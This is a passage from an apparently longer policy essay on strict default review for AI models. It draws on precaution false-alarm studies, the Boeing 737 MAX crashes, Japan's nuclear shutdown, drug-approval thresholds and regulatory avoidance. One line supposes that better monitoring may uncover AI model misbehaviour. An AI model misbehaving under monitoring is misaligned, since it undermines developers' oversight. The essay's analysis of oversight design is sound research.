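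Much depends on who judges the argument and how strong it has to be. METR's finding about the February Risk Report shows that an informed outsider can conclude that the evidence doesn't support a developer's argument. Under Anthropic's policy, that finding had no automatic effect on any model. In a system of safety cases, it would be a reason to keep the model at its current stage until the developer produced a better argument, as long as the person who approves the case isn't also responsible for the launch date.

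## What strict defaults have prevented, cost and encouraged

OpenAI's safety cases are too new for anyone to say how many dangerous models they will stop or how many safe ones they will delay. Other fields have decades of experience with strict and lenient defaults, but their records capture the mistakes of lenient defaults more completely than those of strict ones. A regulator usually learns from the victims that it allowed a dangerous product, but it may never learn that a product it restricted was harmless.

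### Four confirmed false alarms in 88 cases

Critics of precaution have published long lists of scares that they think came to nothing. Hansen and Tickner checked 88 of these cases in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 study of early warnings. The chapter updates an analysis in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

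A case counted as a genuine false alarm if regulators had suspected a risk and taken measures against it, and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67 to 95 per cent) that the risk did not exist. Hansen and Tickner looked first for reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then for national reviews, then for journal articles.

| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
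| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| The critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The count supports the conclusion that most of the critics' examples were poor ones. It doesn't show that only 4 in 88 precautionary measures are mistakes, because the cases weren't a random sample of such measures and 11 of them involved no measure.

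If all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, and regulators had acted on every one, false alarms would rise from 4 to 36, or 41 per cent of the list. Proof of harmlessness is rare. According to the chapter, the international agency that classifies carcinogens had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans.

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the original analysis labelled many uncertain risks as real. According to Cox, it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, for example, and took disputed statistical associations as proof of causation. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but remain confident that false alarms are few. Cox's objection is a good reason to distrust the figure of 28, but it doesn't show that any more of the cases were false alarms, because an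 unproven risk may still be real.

Two of the four genuine false alarms led to government programmes rather than restrictions. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it wrongly expected a plant disease to ruin the harvest again. In 1976 the US government began vaccinating the whole population against a swine flu pandemic that never came. About 40 million people had the vaccine before officials stopped the programme over reports of a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they knew of 107 cases, including six deaths, and the disease was several times as common among vaccinated people as among others. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but the committee's minutes record no real discussion of this.

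The third was a 1977 US requirement for a cancer warning on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats by a mechanism that does not appear to operate in people.

Food irradiation, the fourth case, most resembles a strict default for an unproven product. The FDA withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968, after animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring, and approved no new uses until the early 1980s. It reviewed more than 400 toxicology studies and found only five good enough to support safety on their own. Researchers could not establish a safety margin by testing heavily irradiated food, because the animals refused to eat it. The delay probably did limited harm, since food companies could also reduce contamination through better hygiene, and many shoppers didn't want irradiated food.

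These figures are little help in estimating how often a default of heightened review for AI would raise false alarms, because Hansen and Tickner did not count a decision to study a risk further as a regulatory measure. Their figures would leave out six more weeks of tests on a safe model, as well as the full meetings that ethics boards hold about harmless studies. The swine flu case is a more useful warning for AI developers because it shows that a precaution can itself be a large, untested intervention, as a hurried safety update to a model with hundreds of millions of users might be.

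### The Boeing 737 MAX between its two crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive on 7 November that reminded pilots what to do, and completed a risk analysis on 3 December, according to FlightGlobal.

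The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes that analysis. Even with the directive in place, the FAA's staff expected more than 15 further fatal crashes and more than 2,900 deaths over the 30-year life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft unless Boeing fixed the software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, which it expected by July 2019.

The risk looks smaller over the few months until the fix. Fifteen crashes in 4,800 × 30 aircraft-years is one per 9,600 aircraft-years. If an average of 400 aircraft flew for eight months, that would be 267 aircraft-years, with roughly a 3 per cent chance of a crash and about five deaths on average. (Good Morning America gives the fleet's life as about 45 years, which would reduce the chance to about 2 per cent.) An official who trusted those figures might have thought grounding every aircraft excessive.

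But the analysis assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than 10 seconds to react to the fault and called the result "catastrophic". The committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this with the FAA. If ten pilots in 100 failed, and the risk rose in proportion, the chance of a crash before the fix would be about one in four.

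A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and the European Union on 12 March. That evening the FAA said its review so far provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". The United States grounded it on 13 March, after new satellite data and evidence from the wreckage pointed to similarities between the crashes. The Chinese and European regulators' default after two crashes of a new aircraft was to ground the plane, while the FAA's was to let it fly until somebody showed a common cause.

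No further MAX crashed during those two days, so the difference caused no deaths. The decision in December mattered far more. The FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, later defended it by saying the agency had not known the root cause of the first crash. Aerospace America reported the agency had believed the emergency directive was enough. The FAA told reporters it had used the analysis to validate its decision to issue the directive, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019).

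Dickson's first defence is weak because he also acknowledged in writing that the FAA knew after the first crash that MCAS had responded to a faulty sensor, which was evidence of danger. The FAA did not know how ordinary airline pilots would cope with the fault, and it made a favourable assumption. A rule that sent such unknowns to heightened review would have called for simulator trials with ordinary pilots before anyone relied on the figure of one in 100. Boeing and the FAA did plan simulator tests to settle how much training pilots needed for the revised software, but these were due on 13 March, three days after the second crash.

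An AI developer could be in a similar position if, after a first serious incident, it tells customers to be careful and keeps the model running until the next version is ready. Every copy of a model has the same flaw, as every MAX did, and use can grow in the meantime, just as Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the crashes. An AI company can often pause more easily, since it can switch off one function or return to an older model. But its forecast of the risk will usually be worse than the FAA's, because aviation has much better records of how often things fail.

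### Electricity prices and deaths in Japan

After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors. The last stopped in May 2012, and only two ran again before August 2015. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose by up to 38 per cent in some regions. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimated how many people died because they could no longer afford as much heating.

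The study used monthly data from 21 large cities between 2007 and 2014. Some regions had depended on nuclear power for 44 per cent of their electricity and others hardly at all, so prices rose by different amounts at different times.

1. A 10 per cent price rise reduced household electricity use by about 3 per cent.
2. Each extra day below freezing raised a city's death rate by about 0.7 per cent.
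3. The effect of freezing weather on deaths was larger when electricity cost more.

From the third step, Neidell and colleagues calculated that higher prices caused about 320 deaths a year in the 21 cities, or 1,280 from 2011 to 2014. The cities contained 28 per cent of Japan's population, so the national total over the same period would be more than 4,500 if people elsewhere had similar weather and responded to prices and cold in the same way.

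By comparison, another study projected that radiation from the accident would eventually kill about 130 people, and officials had attributed 1,232 deaths to the evacuation by March 2015. The total, 1,362, is slightly more than the estimate for the 21 cities. The claim that higher prices killed more people than the accident therefore holds only if they also caused deaths in the rest of the country, though fewer than 100 would be enough.

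*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that prices were the main cause. It found that price rises explained only 10 to 30 per cent of the fall in electricity use, and that government campaigns to save power mattered more. It linked those campaigns to nearly 7,710 early deaths a year, especially on very hot days when people used less air conditioning. Neidell and colleagues found no clear effect of prices on deaths in hot weather. Their statistical model allows for yearly changes in each city, which should remove much of the campaigns' influence. But regions that had relied on nuclear power tended to get both higher prices and stricter saving targets, so the two effects are hard to separate completely. Both studies still found that using less electricity after the shutdown led to deaths, so the objection weakens the price explanation more than it weakens that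 conclusion.

A more basic objection is that the accident had already happened when the reactors closed, so closing them could only prevent further accidents. Neither study estimates that benefit. Neidell and colleagues' earlier version, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), included the comparison with the accident's death toll in its abstract, but the abstract of the 2022 revision did not. If another accident would also have caused 1,362 deaths, the shutdown had to prevent more than three such accidents in four years to offset the estimated 4,500 deaths it caused. That seems very unlikely, even if the estimate is twice the true number. The conclusion could change if another accident would have been much worse, or if the comparison included the harm from abandoned towns as well as deaths.

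The lesson for AI is to ask what people will use instead of the system under review. If a company holds back a new medical model, doctors may use last year's model, which is probably a much closer substitute than a cold house is for a heated one. But they might turn to a competitor's model with weaker safeguards, and the review would then increase the risk it was meant to reduce. Japan's shutdown also lasted far longer than six weeks. Regularly deciding whether to keep each reactor off, with an estimate of the harm from doing so, could have limited that harm while inspectors worked.

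### Drug trials and the severity of the disease

Drug regulators also have to weigh false alarms against misses when they read trial results. By convention, a drug that does nothing should have no more than a 2.5 per cent chance of passing.

The best limit depends on how much harm each mistake does. In a simplified example, half of all candidate drugs work. Each drug's trial score is how far its patients' results exceed what chance would normally produce, measured in standard errors (the typical size of the random variation in the score). The score averages 0 for useless drugs and d for useful ones. The regulator approves any drug that scores above a pass mark z. Let K be the harm of approving a useless drug divided by the harm of rejecting a useful one.

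At the best pass mark, approval and rejection do equal expected harm, which happens when the score is exactly K times as likely from a useful drug as from a useless one. With normally distributed scores, that gives:

e^(dz − d²/2) = K, so z = d/2 + ln(K)/d

The table uses d = 2.8, which gives a useful drug an 80 per cent chance of passing at the conventional limit.

| Useless drugs approved | Useful drugs rejected | When this limit is best |
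|---|---|---|
| 1.35 per cent | 28 per cent | A wrong approval does about ten times as much harm as a wrong rejection |
| 2.5 per cent | 20 per cent | A wrong approval does about five times as much harm |
| 8 per cent | 8 per cent | Both mistakes do equal harm |
| 25 per cent | 2 per cent | A wrong rejection does about eight times as much harm |

*Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) gives a fuller version of this calculation for 25 of the most lethal diseases, using American data on the harm each one does. For pancreatic cancer, which the paper treats as a terminal illness with no existing therapy, the best limit was between 23.9 and 27.8 per cent, about ten times the conventional 2.5 per cent. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent. So the conventional limit is much too strict for pancreatic cancer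 and slightly too lenient for prostate cancer.

Someone dying of an untreatable cancer loses relatively little by taking a drug that doesn't work, but might lose years of life if the regulator rejects one that does. A patient with a milder disease has more to lose from side effects.

A lenient limit may change which drugs companies submit. Lo expects it to encourage them to develop more innovative treatments, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Clinical trial study design* (2017), but it could also encourage them to submit drugs that are less likely to work. If the share of candidates that work fell from a half to a fifth in the simplified example, the best limit for the deadliest disease would fall from 25 to about 12 per cent.

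The principle applies to AI where the people who need a system also bear most of its risks. A regulator could reasonably accept weaker evidence for a diagnostic tool in a region with no doctors than for the same tool in a city hospital. The principle applies much less well to a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, because the victims would never have chosen to use it. The conventional limit also mainly concerns whether a drug works, whereas the argument about AI models is mostly about whether they are safe. A developer could still set the standard of proof separately for each use, so a chemistry tutor doesn't have to meet the standard for an agent that runs laboratory equipment.

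### Defaults that force disclosure

The cases so far concern mistakes about products, but a default also changes what companies do before any review. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), the American legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a default that the better-informed party to a contract dislikes, because that party can avoid the default only by revealing what it knows.

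Their best-known example is an English case from 1854. A carrier delivered a mill's broken shaft late, and the mill stood idle for longer than it should have. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because the carrier had no reason to expect them. This rule gives customers with an unusual amount at stake a reason to tell the carrier beforehand, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

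Wendy Wagner, an American scholar of environmental law, found the opposite incentive in the law on toxic products. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), she pointed out that victims normally have to prove that a chemical harmed them, so a manufacturer that never tests its chemical leaves them without evidence. She proposed that if a manufacturer had not done basic safety tests, courts should presume that its product caused the harm unless the manufacturer could prove otherwise.

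Suppose a test costs $2 million, and a strict default costs a developer $20 million in delay unless its system passes. A developer that thinks its system has a 90 per cent chance of passing expects to save $18 million by testing, so it tests. One that puts the chance at 5 per cent expects to save only $1 million, less than the cost of the test, so it doesn't. The reviewer can therefore infer that a developer that refuses to test puts its chance of passing below 10 per cent. Under a lenient default, neither developer saves anything by testing, and a bad result could cost them sales.

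The strict default for new medical devices worked roughly this way for IDx-DR, whose maker paid for a 900-person trial to get the device out of the strictest class. But Ayres and Gertner's argument depends on one side having the information or being able to get it. AI developers often don't know what their own models can do. If no available test could settle the question, a strict default causes delay without disclosure.

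### Ways around a strict default

Companies can also escape a strict default without producing useful evidence, for example by avoiding whatever triggers it. Boeing aimed to design the 737 MAX so that pilots who already flew the previous 737 would not need simulator training. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not fly the two models interchangeably. The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing left out some safety features, including a backup system for calculating airspeed, because they might have led the FAA to require simulator training. Pilots received about two hours of computer-based training. In January 2020, Boeing recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots.

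American landowners have also acted to avoid triggering restrictions. *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael, 2003) found that forest owners in North Carolina were more likely to cut their trees, and to cut them young, if protected woodpeckers lived nearby. The birds need old pines, and their arrival would have restricted logging.

A regulator can reduce avoidance by using several triggers, keeping the power to review products that fall just short of them, and increasing requirements gradually so that a small design change doesn't save a company millions. It should also never treat a product more strictly just because the company added a safety feature. For AI, that means a company that installs better monitoring and then finds more misbehaviour shouldn't be worse off than one that never looked.

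Companies can also avoid stricter review by testing less, especially when a bad result has worse consequences than no result. The old American chemicals law required companies to submit the safety data they had but not to produce any. Only about 15 per cent of notices for new chemicals included health or safety tests, according to an EPA estimate that the Government Accountability Office published in 2005. A company can also run a test and not disclose the result, as Boeing did with a simulator test. The pressure that Karnofsky described at Anthropic suggests that staff may also interpret results generously. A regulator can respond by requiring the same basic tests from everyone, treating a missing result at least as strictly as a bad one, and having outsiders run or observe the most important tests. It also needs penalties for concealment that exceed the cost of a longer review.

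Strict review can also turn into routine paperwork. In December 2018, Boeing told the FAA that it had finished an important failure analysis before it redesigned MCAS and had not repeated it afterwards. It had also never tested in a simulator what would happen if one sensor failed and the other then gave false readings, because it considered that extremely improbable. Boeing concluded that none of this broke the rules. In a draft review in February 2019, the FAA agreed, writing that its oversight "did not reveal any noncompliance". A month later the second aircraft crashed. Such reviews are more useful if the developer must repeat its analysis after any significant change and the reviewer must state beforehand what result would stop the product. The reviewer should also ask some questions the developer can't prepare for.

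A company may respond to a strict rule by moving. In December 2016, Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required. The state cancelled the cars' registrations, and Uber took them to Arizona, which required no such permit. In March 2018, one of its test cars killed a pedestrian there. Because Uber had moved, there is no way to tell whether California's permit requirement would have prevented the death. A rule that applies wherever people use a system, as the EU's AI Act largely does, is harder to escape by moving an office or a data centre. But the company can still withhold the product from that market, leaving residents without it. Governments can make both responses less attractive by agreeing on common tests, so that a developer doesn't have to repeat the same work in every country.

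Strict rules can favour large firms, which can spread the cost of compliance over more sales. The clearest measurements come from privacy law. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15 per cent within a week of the EU's data protection rules taking effect in May 2018. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17 per cent. Most of this effect had disappeared by the end of the year, although it lasted in advertising. The effect may differ in size for AI, because privacy rules are not a default for untested products, but small developers would probably also struggle to pay for tests that cost millions. Regulators can help by publishing the tests, subsidising places to run them and letting a small company rely on an earlier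 review of the model it builds on. Exempting small companies altogether is riskier, because they can release dangerous models too.
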